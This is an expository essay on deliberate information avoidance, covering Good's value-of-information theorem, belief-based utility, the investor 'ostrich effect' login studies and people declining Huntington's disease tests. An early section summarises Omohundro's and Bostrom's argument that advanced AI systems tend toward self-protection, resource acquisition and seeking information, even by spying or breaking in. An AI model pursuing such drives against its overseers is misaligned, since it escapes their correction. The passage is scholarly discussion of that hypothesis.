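# Deliberate information avoidance and the claim that every agent seeks knowledge

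## Why knowledge is expected to help with almost any goal

Information avoidance is the choice not to learn something that one knows is available and would refuse even if it were free. Economists and psychologists have recorded it in investors, patients and managers. In one experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants a test for two forms of the herpes virus. To avoid the results, 5 per cent were willing to give up $10 for type 1 and 16 per cent for type 2, a sexually transmitted infection that most participants regarded as more serious. Neither infection has a cure, but people who know they are infected can take care not to pass it on.

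*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a survey of the field, contrasts cases of deliberate information avoidance with the standard economic analysis of decisions. In that analysis, information is valuable only to the extent that it leads to better decisions, and useless information does no harm because a person can ignore it. A person should therefore never turn down free and truthful information, except when ignorance gives a strategic advantage.

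Writers on artificial intelligence have extended this idea beyond humans, claiming that any intelligent agent will want knowledge, whatever else it wants.

### A means to almost any end

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The agent pursues everything else as a means, and some means are useful for many different final goals. Money, for example, is useful both to a stamp collector and to someone who wants to feed the hungry. A convergent instrumental goal is a means that helps with such a wide range of final goals that we can expect very different agents to pursue it.

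The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro did not at first treat knowledge as a separate category, and the resources he names in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) are space, time, free energy and matter. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, discusses information as a resource and expects systems to seek it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot does not value money in itself, but it has a reason to get some because money buys chess books and tutors.

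The early work contained an indirect argument for knowledge. Omohundro held that a system able to rewrite itself would try to remove its own irrationalities, because each one can make it lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and end up no better off. Taken to its limit, this process produces an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Given a few further conditions, free information provably never hurts such an agent on average.

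The philosopher Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He includes knowledge under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, and for similar reasons agents will "tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information".

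Bostrom hedges this claim and spends more of the passage on exceptions than on the claim itself. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep, so an agent may sensibly prefer to have less of it. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent that can consult reliable experts may have little need to know things itself. Some agents may have final goals that involve ignorance of certain facts, like a reader who wants to be surprised by the end of a detective story. Other exceptions arise when other agents are present, because an agent may need to make a strategic commitment, signal something about itself, or satisfy somebody's preferences about what it knows.

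In a footnote he discusses the formal models in which the value of information is never negative. He notes that they rest on idealisations that often fail in the real world, such as the assumptions that knowledge has no final value and that agents are not transparent to other agents. If others can see what an agent knows, they can act on it, and the agent may end up worse off.

Bostrom also expects less coherence from agents than Omohundro does. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, so it has no strong general reason to remove them all. He is confident that cognitive enhancement has very high value in only one case, that of an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. He thinks each of the countervailing reasons often applies to human beings. On his account, an agent will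 want to know things that bear on its goals unless it has one of these reasons not to.

### The theorem behind the claim

The mathematical support for this expectation is older than the debate about AI. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Suppose someone is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and much else about the race. On the view of probability Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is unclear why the better-informed one should guide the bet.

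In a three-page note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent who can get free information before choosing expects to do at least as well by looking at it as by ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had already proved something similar in the 1920s, in two unpublished manuscript pages. The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

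To illustrate the proof, suppose a person has an illness with probability 0.2. Treatment costs 10 and prevents all the harm, while untreated illness costs 100. Going without treatment has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so she takes the treatment. Now suppose a doctor first offers her a free test that is never wrong. She pays 10 for treatment if the test is positive and nothing if it is negative, so her expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The value of information is the expected result of the best choice made after learning something, minus the expected result of the best choice made without learning it. The test's value is therefore 8, because it lowers her expected cost from 10 to 2.

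The table breaks these figures up. Each cell holds the cost of a choice in one condition, multiplied by the probability of that condition.

| | Ill (0.2) | Healthy (0.8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Do not treat | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cheaper choice in each column | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who chooses before the test has to pick a whole row, and the lower row total is 10, for treating in both columns. If she chooses after the test, she can pick separately in each column. Her total then can't exceed 10, because she can still treat in both columns and will switch only where the other cell is lower.

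Nothing in this depends on there being two choices or two results, or on the accuracy of the test. Take any set of acts, and an observation with any number of possible results. For each act j and each result k, let f(j, k) be the expected utility of the act given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Adding up f(j, k) over all the results gives the expected utility of act j as things stand now. An agent who decides at once gets the largest of these sums. An agent who looks first gets, for each result, the largest f available under that result, and so on average the sum of those. Good's theorem comes down to the inequality

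Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

which holds because, under each result, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for the act that would have been best overall. The average of the best choices is never worse than the best choice on average. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result, and then the observation could not have improved the decision.

A test is therefore valuable only because it might lead to a better decision, and one that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. In the example, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of illness is above 0.1. Suppose that the test is right 60 per cent of the time, for ill and healthy people alike. A negative result lowers the probability she assigns to being ill from 0.2 to about 0.14, which is still above 0.1, so she takes the treatment anyway and the test is worth nothing to her. If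 the test is right 90 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.03, so she skips the treatment, and the test is worth 5.4.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms draws this as a graph of the best expected utility an agent can reach against the probability it assigns to some fact. The line sags in the middle because an uncertain agent must choose an act that suits neither possibility perfectly. A perfect test raises the agent's expected utility to the straight line between the two ends, and the gap between the lines is the value of the test. In the medical example, the gap is widest, at 9, for a person with a prior of 0.1, who is undecided about treatment. At 0.9 it has shrunk to 1, since she will almost certainly need the treatment. Skyrms also shows that the theorem still holds when evidence makes people more confident but not certain. Roughly,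 the agent only has to regard the coming change of mind as genuine learning, so that its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with.

The theorem is about averages, which the agent works out from her own probabilities before she looks, so she can be right to look and still end up worse off. With the 90 per cent test, there is a 2 per cent chance that she is ill and gets a negative result. She then skips the treatment she would have taken without the test, and bears the full loss of 100.

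The same proof works with reproductive success in place of utility, which helps support a claim about agents in general. Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, restate it for an organism that samples its surroundings before acting, then add a cost c for sampling, which formalizes Bostrom's point about costs. Sometimes the animal gains nothing by sampling, for example because only one action will save it or because the informative cue will not appear. Information is then worth exactly −c, and an animal that stays ignorant does better. Field and Bonsall suggest that the reduced awareness of sleeping animals might have begun this way, but they have not tested the idea.

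### What the proof takes for granted

Good's theorem needs five conditions, and Skyrms supplies memorable ways for some of them to fail.

- The information is free. Once its price exceeds the gain from better choices, even an agent with nothing against knowledge will turn it down.
- The agent's goals are about outcomes only, and its own beliefs are not among those outcomes. In the table, treatment costs 10 whether or not the person has learnt that she is ill.
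- The agent will update correctly, and knows it. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. The prisoner has no reason to want the experiment.
- The agent's later choices will follow its present goals. A compulsive loser might draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then pick the worst act available. Present bias, the extra weight that people give to what happens now, is a more familiar way for later choices to depart from earlier plans.
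- No one reacts to what the agent knows, and the act of finding out leaves the situation as it was. A bargaining partner may well react. As for finding out, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and lights it beforehand to make sure.

Bostrom's exceptions match this list fairly well. Information is not free when acquiring it takes resources, an agent whose final goal is ignorance has a goal about its own beliefs, and commitments, signalling and transparency all involve someone else who reacts. In this passage he does not discuss agents who distrust their own future reasoning or choices.

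Some decision rules other than expected utility also allow an agent to refuse free information. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, by Grünwald and Halpern, considers agents with imprecise probabilities, who use a set of probability measures instead of a single one. Suppose such an agent knows that an event has probability 1/3 but has no idea how a certain clue bears on it. If the agent ignores the clue, it predicts that the event will not happen and is wrong a third of the time. If it sees the clue, then whatever the clue turns out to be, every probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with what it knows, so an agent that guards against the worst case tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. Lara Buchak has reached a similar conclusion about risk-weighted utility, which allows agents to give extra weight to bad outcomes. If the extra weight is large enough, such an agent turns down the 90 per cent test,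 because of the 2 per cent chance of a false all-clear, and pays 10 for certain. These are exceptions for anyone who accepts the rules, but the rules are disputed, and Grünwald and Halpern themselves doubt that guarding against the worst case is always the right standard. The exceptions also have little to do with avoiding a herpes result out of dread.

### When beliefs matter in themselves

The herpes test most obviously casts doubt on the condition that people care only about outcomes. Belief-based utility is satisfaction or distress that comes from what one believes, apart from what happens. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy built it into the formal theory of choice in 2001 by letting people have preferences over anticipatory feelings, such as anxiety, as well as over ordinary outcomes. Their agents still maximise an expected value, but a test now affects how an agent feels in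 the meantime as well as informing its next decision.

The medical example can be extended by adding a term for distress, D × p², where p is the probability the person assigns to being ill and D is her distress when she is certain of it. Before the test, p is 0.2 and her distress is 0.04D. The perfect test has a 0.2 chance of making her certain she is ill and a 0.8 chance of making her certain she is healthy, so her expected distress is 0.2 × D + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2D. The test therefore raises her expected distress by 0.16D and lowers her other expected losses by 8, as before. She refuses it when 0.16D exceeds 8, which happens when D exceeds 50. At D = 50, the distress of knowing she is ill is half as bad as the illness would be if untreated.

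A large D makes her refuse the test because her distress rises with the square of the probability. At a probability of 0.2, she feels only a twenty-fifth of the distress she would feel if she were certain. If her distress were simply D × p, it would be 0.2D before the test and 0.2D on average after it, so she would take the test however large D was. Some people are nearly as distressed at a probability of 0.2 as they would be at 1. The test would reduce their distress on average, so they would want it even if no treatment existed. Strong dread therefore makes someone refuse information only if it grows faster than in proportion to the probability.

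On Skyrms's graph, the need to make a decision makes the utility line sag, and distress of this kind makes it bulge upwards. Whether the person looks depends on which effect is larger, which varies with her prior, p. For any prior of 0.1 or more, she refuses if D is above 10/p, which is 50 at a prior of 0.2, 20 at 0.5 and about 11 at 0.9. People at higher risk therefore refuse more readily in this model, because they would take the treatment anyway and have less use for the result.

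A less accurate test can also be more acceptable than a perfect one. When D is 55, she refuses the perfect test but accepts one that is right 90 per cent of the time, because a positive result from it still leaves her some hope. She accepts this less accurate test as long as D is below about 63.

These numbers depend on the assumption that distress is proportional to p², which may not hold for a given patient. The example also assumes that treatment does nothing for the patient's peace of mind. If it did, bad news would be easier to bear and she would refuse less often.

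In this model, a person who declines the test when D is above 50 isn't making a mistake, because declining minimizes her total expected cost. Golman and colleagues similarly see nothing inherently irrational in real people avoiding information that they suspect will undermine their well-being, and they count the pleasure and pain of beliefs as a legitimate part of welfare. They add that this avoidance may harm others, such as the students of a bad teacher who may be happier never looking at his course ratings.

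She also need not want ignorance for its own sake. She wants it as a means to avoid suffering, just as the agents Omohundro and Bostrom describe want knowledge as a means to their goals. Whether Bostrom's exceptions cover an agent like her is a harder question than it may look.

### What counts as avoidance

People often fail to learn useful things, mostly for reasons other than avoidance. Golman and colleagues use the term "active information avoidance" only when a person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free.

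A person can be aware that information exists without knowing its content. A lecturer, for example, can know that her students have rated the course without knowing whether the ratings are good. People can also avoid information when they already know the content. Someone who knows his account is empty may still not check the balance, and a researcher whose paper was rejected may leave the reviewers' comments unread. People can also avoid information by not attending to it when it is in front of them. In a 1967 experiment by Brock and Balloun, listeners could press a button to clear static from a speech. Smokers were more eager to clear it from a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than from one that supported the link.

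The requirement of free access excludes people who are merely saving money or effort. Someone who leaves a report unread because she has better things to do is not avoiding it in this sense. In practice, the two can be hard to distinguish, because most information takes some money or effort to get. Suppose that the perfect test in the example has a price of 5, and that two people decline it. One has a D of 30. She would be better off by 3.2 if the test were free, so she declines because of the price. The other has a D of 60 and would be worse off by 1.6 even if the test were free. Only the second person, whose dread is greater, is avoiding information, but an observer would see both decline the same test. To tell them apart, a researcher can offer the test for free or, as Ganguly and Tasoff did, see who will pay to avoid the result.

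## Investors who check their accounts less when markets fall

The ostrich effect is the tendency to look at one's own finances less often when one expects bad news. Logins to online accounts are a good place to look for this kind of information avoidance because an investor can check the value of her savings in a few seconds, for free. A declined medical test is harder to interpret, since the patient may be avoiding the expense or inconvenience of the test rather than the result. If an investor wanted the figure only for her decisions, she would have no obvious reason to look less often after the market falls.

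### Two uses of the term

Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "Ostrich Effect" and the Relationship between the Liquidity and the Yields of Financial Assets*, used the term to explain why Israeli treasury bills paid a higher yield than bank deposits that were equally risky but harder to cash in. Investors usually want a higher return for tying up their money, so the deposits should have paid more. The gap was larger in uncertain periods, and taxes, risk and transaction costs could not account for it. Galai and Sade suggested that some savers accept a lower return on deposits because they avoid the steady flow of market news, including news of losses, that comes with easily traded assets.

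Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, applied the term to how often investors check their accounts. The investor they describe wants more or less news depending on what she already suspects, whereas Galai and Sade's saver always prefers less.

### A model of when looking pays

Their model has two dates. At the first, the investor hears how the market has done and uses this to estimate the return on her own portfolio. The estimate is right on average, but her actual return may be higher or lower. She can look at her account now or wait until the second date, when she will learn the exact figure anyway, so she is choosing only when to find out.

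The investor's feelings at each date depend on the gap between the return she believes she has made and her reference point, the return she has got used to, which starts at zero. Looking at her account strengthens her feeling at the first date, multiplying it by 1 + α. It also brings her reference point fully up to date, so she feels nothing at the second date. If she doesn't look, her reference point moves only part of the way, and a fraction θ of the expected gap remains at the second date.

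Suppose her feelings are proportional to the gap, α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. The table gives her average feelings when the market news leads her to expect a gain or a loss of 10.

| Market signal | Choice | Feeling now | Feeling later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | Look | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| +10 | Wait | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| −10 | Look | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| −10 | Wait | −10 | −2 | −12 |

The investor checks her account after a good signal and waits after a bad one. The difference between looking and waiting is (α − θ) times the signal, so this pattern appears whenever α is larger than θ. If θ is larger, she does the opposite, looking at bad news promptly to get used to it and leaving good news for later. The model allows both patterns, so only data can show which is more common.

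Most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. When the market is flat, an investor's own holdings may be slightly up or slightly down, and looking magnifies both the pleasure of a gain and the pain of a loss, so on average she does better by waiting. In both data sets that Karlsson and colleagues examined, investors looked less often in flat markets than in rising ones. Karlsson and colleagues also expected people to look more often in flat markets than in sharply falling ones, but they found only mixed support for this. They also allow for the chance that looking will reveal a worthwhile trade. In the table, the investor would look even after a fall if that chance were worth more than 3 to her. They expect it to be worth most after large moves in either direction, so someone who cared only about trading would look most often after big rises and big falls.

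The patient in the earlier example refused a test because of what it might lead her to believe. The investor in the table would put off looking even if she were certain that her account would match her estimate, because looking changes how strongly she feels about what she already believes. Karlsson and colleagues consider this fully rational if she correctly predicts her own feelings. She draws the right conclusion from the market news and chooses not to dwell on it, so she isn't deceiving herself.

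### Login records in Sweden and the United States

Karlsson and colleagues tested the model on two sets of daily totals. The first came from the Swedish state pension system, which lets citizens choose how to invest part of their contributions. Between January 2002 and October 2004, an average of 9,761 people a day looked at their accounts without changing their investments. When the Stockholm index stood 1 per cent higher relative to its average over the previous four days, people made 120 to 140 more of these look-ups, an increase of just over 1 per cent. The estimate was only weakly significant in one of the two versions of the analysis.

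The second set came from the American investment company Vanguard and ran from January 2006 to June 2008. The same rise in the American market went with 18,000 to 23,000 extra logins, an increase of roughly 5 per cent on the daily average of about 417,000. The increase was clearly significant in both versions. But daily totals cannot show whether the same people looked more in good times and less in bad.

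In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues followed individual Vanguard accounts through 2007 and 2008. From records of 1,168,309 people with workplace retirement accounts, they drew a random sample of 100,000 who received no paper statements, so that logins would capture most of the attention these people gave their savings. The average member was 46 and held 77 per cent of the account in shares. The median member logged in on 36 days in the two years and traded on one. Any single look is unlikely to change such a person's decisions, so even a mild feeling about the news could determine whether she looks.

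The number of people logging in was 9.5 per cent lower on the day after a fall in the Dow Jones index than on the day after a rise. Falls over the rest of the previous week and month each reduced it further. Logins also fell by about 4 per cent when the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect the market to be, rose by 10 points. These changes are modest, since most people who would have logged in after a rise still did so after a fall. The comparison also has no neutral baseline, so it can't show whether people were avoiding bad news or seeking out good news.

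Investors differed a good deal. Sicherman and colleagues estimated each person's response separately, but most people had too few logins for a clear result. Of the 13,862 whose response was statistically clear, 79 per cent checked their accounts less after falls and 21 per cent checked more. If nobody responded to the market, a test at this significance level would still wrongly flag about 2,400 people in each direction. Chance could therefore explain most of the 2,900 people who checked more, but only a minority of the 10,962 who checked less.

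Investors tended to respond the same way in both years, though not very reliably. The correlation between a person's response in 2007 and in 2008 was 0.39, but only 0.17 when Sicherman and colleagues compared people's ranks, which stops extreme cases from dominating. Among people with clear responses in both years, the figures were 0.46 and 0.37. They conclude that the ostrich effect is a stable trait. The full-sample rank correlation only weakly supports this, although noise in each year's estimates would make any real stability look smaller than it is.

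Wealthier investors looked more often overall but also showed a stronger ostrich effect. On average, a given investor was 1.7 percentage points less likely to log in the day after a market fall, and each extra $100,000 in the account added about 0.2 points to that difference. The effect also grew as the same investor's balance grew, so its link with wealth doesn't merely reflect differences between rich and poor people. It was stronger in men than in women, and stronger in older people, who are closer to needing the money. These patterns fit the idea that people look away when the news would hurt more, since the same percentage loss is a larger sum in a larger account.

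After a one-day fall of more than about 3 per cent, however, people logged in more than after a day of no change, even those who otherwise logged in less when markets fell. Most of these large falls came in the crash of late 2008. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that people may have been considering whether to rearrange their investments, or may simply have been curious.

### Looking again when there is nothing new

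Markets close at the weekend, so someone who checks her account on Saturday and again on Sunday sees the same prices twice and cannot trade on them until Monday. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, the second look has no value as information, because she already knows what it will show. If people check on both days more often after a good week, it is probably because they enjoy looking.

Sicherman and colleagues counted these double logins over 92 weekends. When the market's return over the preceding week was 1 percentage point higher, about 1.5 per cent more people logged in on both days. Some may have forgotten the figure or been planning a trade for Monday, but neither explains why double logins were more common after a good week, especially since investors in this sample who logged in on weekdays were more likely to trade when the market had fallen.

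*Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025), a later study of brokerage accounts, similarly distinguishes the pleasure or pain of paying attention to something from that of learning it. Its login records show that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their shares. In its experiments, investors were more willing to do a paid task that involved attending to an earlier investment if that investment had gained value. Attending to a winning share motivated them more than doubling the pay did. The experiments are better evidence than the login records because the researchers chose what participants had to look at and how much they earned for it.

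*You Only Watch When You're Winning*, an earlier paper from the same group (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and Stewart), compared investors who had just bought shares. Those whose shares then fell were less likely to log in to their accounts than those whose shares rose. Investors also logged in less on unexpectedly sunny days, which suggests that checking an account is partly a pastime that competes with others.

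### The meerkat effect

In *The Meerkat Effect*, Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) found that investors logged in to their accounts more when the market moved in either direction, although the researchers had expected fewer logins when it fell. The study covered 617 British clients of Barclays Wealth Management from 2004 to 2009, using login and trading records and a personality survey. A 1 per cent rise in the London market went with about 6 per cent more logins on the same day than when prices did not move, and a 1 per cent fall went with about 2 per cent more. The researchers named the pattern after the meerkat, which raises its head to look around whenever something happens.

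These figures are more consistent with the ostrich effect than the name suggests. Logins rose three times as much for good news as for bad. One can split the result into an increase of about 4 per cent for a 1 per cent move in either direction and a further 2 per cent that is added for a rise and subtracted for a fall. Duane Seppi, who helped develop the 2009 model, suggested this kind of explanation to Gherzi and colleagues, in which an interest in any market movement masks an underlying ostrich effect. The model predicts something similar for people who have trades to make.

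If some clients log in during market falls in order to trade, the response to falls should shrink when trading days are excluded, and to some extent it does. When Gherzi and colleagues excluded days on which a client traded, a 1 per cent fall raised logins by only about 0.4 per cent, while a rise had nearly the same effect as before. Logins without trades went down after a bad five-day period. This test is imperfect because clients who logged in during a falling market were more likely to trade, so excluding trades removes a larger share of logins on bad days than on good ones.

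The weekend results are harder to reconcile with a hidden ostrich effect. Weekend logins increased after both good and bad Fridays, and slightly more after bad ones. Double logins also increased after bad Fridays, the opposite of what Sicherman and colleagues found.

Differences between the investors probably explain part of the conflict. Barclays invited only clients who made more than one trade a year, and the 617 who completed the survey logged in on 37 per cent of trading days. Sicherman's investors were saving for retirement and logged in on about 12 per cent of all days. Active traders have more use for bad news, are less able to avoid it for long, and may spend the weekend planning what to do on Monday. Gherzi and colleagues also compared logins with the market's movement on the same day, while Sicherman and colleagues used its movement on the day before.

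Some people may also want to get bad news over with. Gherzi and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment by Berns and others, in which participants chose a stronger electric shock to spend less time dreading it. In the 2009 model, this corresponds to an investor whose θ is larger than her α, for whom a loss lingers until she faces it. Consistent with this, clients in the personality survey who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety, increased their logins more steeply when the market fell and less steeply when it rose. The difference was small, but it goes against the natural assumption that the most anxious people look away.

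Sicherman and colleagues reply that several motives are at work, that different ones dominate after small and large market moves, and that their own sample is far larger. But a larger sample of retirement savers is weak evidence about active traders, so it doesn't rule out the meerkat effect. The ostrich effect has good support among long-term investors who rarely trade, while the evidence for active investors is mixed.

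### Other explanations for the drop in logins

Having less reason to trade is probably not why investors look less in falling markets. Among people in Sicherman's sample who logged in, the share who traded was about an eighth higher after a fall than after other days. This is only partial evidence, because people who log in on a bad day may already have a trade in mind. In the Swedish records, look-ups had a correlation of 0.35 with the market index when the number of transactions was held constant, while transactions had a correlation of only 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, when look-ups were held constant. Tax is not a likely reason either, because trades within the American retirement accounts had no tax consequences.

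Logins still dropped by about 8 per cent after a one-day market fall when Sicherman and colleagues controlled for front-page articles about the stock market in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, expected volatility and earlier returns. The articles matter because newspapers might also prompt people to look when the market is doing well, and each additional article went with about 4 per cent more logins.

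People whose accounts held no shares provide a further test of whether press coverage explains the pattern, because they read the same newspapers. Among the 1,707 of them with a clear response to the stock market, 67 per cent checked their accounts more when it fell. The 2009 model predicts that they would not respond at all, so this result does not fully support it. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that bonds may have been rising when shares fell, or that these people were pleased to have stayed out of the market. Under either explanation, a falling stock market was good news for them, whereas a general effect of press coverage would have made them check less, as other investors did.

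The financial press has even less influence on how often people check their bank accounts, since it doesn't report their balances. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2025) used bank records to compare people's logins with their own usual habits. People logged in more when they had more cash and when income arrived. They logged in less as soon as their balance went negative, and less still as the overdraft grew, even though an overdrawn person would seem to have a good reason to watch her account. But some of the extra logins in good times may be practical, because a customer with money to spend also has more to decide.

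A more flattering explanation is that investors look away to stop themselves from selling in a panic. Earlier research suggests that small investors tend to sell shares after prices drop and then fail to buy back before prices recover. Investors who don't look avoid this mistake. Sicherman and colleagues found that ostriches, the investors who look less after falls, traded less in falling markets than other investors. Among clear ostriches whose trading also varied clearly with the market, 117 traded more after rises and 88 traded more after falls. Among the equivalent group of people who looked more after falls, 5 traded more after rises and 42 traded more after falls.

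Not looking may therefore protect some people from panic selling, but self-protection is unlikely to be the motive for most of the behaviour. It doesn't explain why investors look at the same gains on both Saturday and Sunday. It should also be strongest in a crash, when the temptation to sell is greatest, but that is when the investors in Sicherman's study started looking again. The study's records also don't distinguish purchases from sales, so investors who didn't look may have missed bargains as well as avoided panic sales.

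### What not looking costs

There seems to be no good estimate of how much money the ostrich effect costs investors. Sicherman and colleagues leave comparing ostriches' returns with other investors' to future research, and it isn't obvious which group would earn more. They note that daily and weekly market movements tend to reverse, so an investor who misses the chance to sell after a brief fall may gain. Over longer periods, falls tend to continue, and ignoring them could be expensive.

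Not looking may also affect how much risk people take. Ostriches hold more of their savings in shares, and Karlsson and colleagues suggest that selective attention could help people tolerate risks that pay off in the long run. If so, some investors may be richer because they don't look. But Sicherman and colleagues found that a person's ostrich behaviour weakened when the proportion of bonds in her account rose, which suggests that at least part of the link arises because holding shares leads people to look away.

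The yield gap that Galai and Sade found in Israel is still the closest thing to a price for avoiding information. If their explanation is correct, savers who chose deposits accepted a lower yield, with no reduction in risk, to hear less about their losses.

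## People at risk of Huntington's or Alzheimer's disease who decline a test

A predictive test shows whether a healthy person will later develop a disease, or how likely that is. Waiting won't improve the result, and once the person has heard it, they can't unlearn it. By contrast, an investor who avoids checking her account after a market fall can look a month later, when prices may have recovered.

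Much of what researchers know about declining such tests comes from Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that causes involuntary movements, mental decline and psychiatric problems. It occurs when a short stretch of DNA in a single gene repeats too many times. One faulty copy of the gene is enough, so each child of a carrier has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the disease. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, death follows about 20 years later, and no approved treatment slows the disease. Predictive testing began in 1986 with an indirect method, and since 1993 laboratories have been able to examine the gene itself in a blood sample. Carriers with 40 or more repeats will develop the disease, while some with 36 to 39 never do.

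### How many people take the test

Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 predictive tests between 1993 and 2014 at the 23 British testing centres. They estimate that 17.4 per cent of adults at 50 per cent risk took the test from 1994 onwards. There is no register of people at risk, so they estimated the total at about 48,000 by assuming 4.2 people at risk for each patient. Earlier studies often overstated uptake because they ignored people who become newly at risk each year. Studies that corrected for this found uptake of 15.4 per cent in the Australian state of Victoria and 12 to 15 per cent in Northern Ireland.

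British centres carried out about 535 tests a year on people at 50 per cent risk between 1994 and 1998, but only about 362 a year after that. The people who most wanted to know may have been tested first. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, a more recent review by Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues (2025), still puts the share who decline at more than 75 per cent.

In surveys during the 1980s, before the test was available, more than half of people at risk typically said they would want it, but fewer took it once they could. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) note in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that uptake of genetic tests in general is usually a good deal higher for hypothetical tests than for real ones.

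Not everyone in the untested majority is avoiding information. Some don't know that a relative has the disease, and others would have to travel a long way for several counselling sessions. Better evidence therefore comes from people who know they are at risk.

### What untested people believe and do

Oster and her co-authors used records from PHAROS, a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk and had not taken the test when they enrolled. The study began in 1999 and followed them for up to ten years. At visits about every nine months, a clinician who did not know their gene status examined them for signs of the disease. Participants rated their chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100, and in most of the yearly surveys they reported recent events in their lives.

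About 7 per cent took the test during the study, and about 5 per cent did so before showing any signs. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and the total was perhaps twice that with the consultations most centres require. These rates of testing were close to those for people at risk in general, which suggests that admitting only untested people did not produce an unusually reluctant sample.

Participants were more likely to take the test when a clinician had seen signs of the disease, especially if the signs had recently increased. Testing did not rise as people aged without symptoms, even though a symptom-free person's chance of carrying a typical form of the genetic fault falls from 49 per cent in her late twenties to about 4 per cent in her late fifties.

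Untested participants underestimated their own risk. Those with few signs put it at about 40 per cent on average, when it was about 50. As the actual risk rose towards 100 per cent, the average estimate rose only to just over 50. Among people whose signs made clinicians at least 99 per cent confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

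Oster and colleagues then compared eight kinds of event: pregnancy, marriage, divorce, a new job, retirement, a major financial change, and changes in churchgoing and in recreation. Five were more common among people who were certain they carried the gene than among people who were certain they did not: retirement, divorce, a major financial change, a change in recreation and, more surprisingly, a pregnancy in the family. Knowing that life will be short may lead people to have children sooner, but the pregnancy result comes from a very small sample.

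Untested people behaved almost exactly like people who knew they did not carry the gene. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group reported an event in the past year than known non-carriers did, after adjustment for age, sex and education.

| | Retirement | Financial change | Change in recreation | All five events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, no signs | −0.7 | 0.2 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
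| Untested, strong signs | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Certain they carry the gene | 5.8 | 15.8 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

People with strong signs had more than a 90 per cent chance of carrying the gene. If their behaviour had matched their risk, the figure in the last column would have been above 9 instead of 1.9. The margin of error is wide for single events but not wide enough to explain that gap. Retirement is a partial exception, since people with strong signs retired more often than non-carriers, though less often than known carriers.

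These comparisons assume that untested people would act like people who know their status if they learned their own. People who choose a test may differ in other ways from those who decline one, and some known carriers were already ill, though controlling for the severity of their symptoms made no difference.

Education was not one of the eight events, because most participants had finished it before they enrolled. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012) studied it separately in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* and found that people with a shorter life expectancy completed less education and job training. A test result could also help people make decisions about education, if it came early enough.

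### Why dread is not enough

The patient in the earlier medical example refused a test out of dread, but she knew her risk and took the treatment because of it. Someone like her who was 95 per cent likely to carry the Huntington's gene might well refuse the test, but she would still plan for illness, and she would say 95 per cent if a researcher asked about her risk. Most PHAROS participants with strong signs neither planned for illness nor reported a risk that high. Participants at higher risk were also more willing to take the test, whereas people at higher risk in the medical example were more willing to refuse it.

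The behaviour of participants without signs is weaker evidence that people hold inaccurate beliefs about their risk. Someone with a risk of just under 50 per cent might reasonably plan on staying healthy, since that is the likelier outcome. The case for inaccurate beliefs therefore depends mainly on participants with strong signs.

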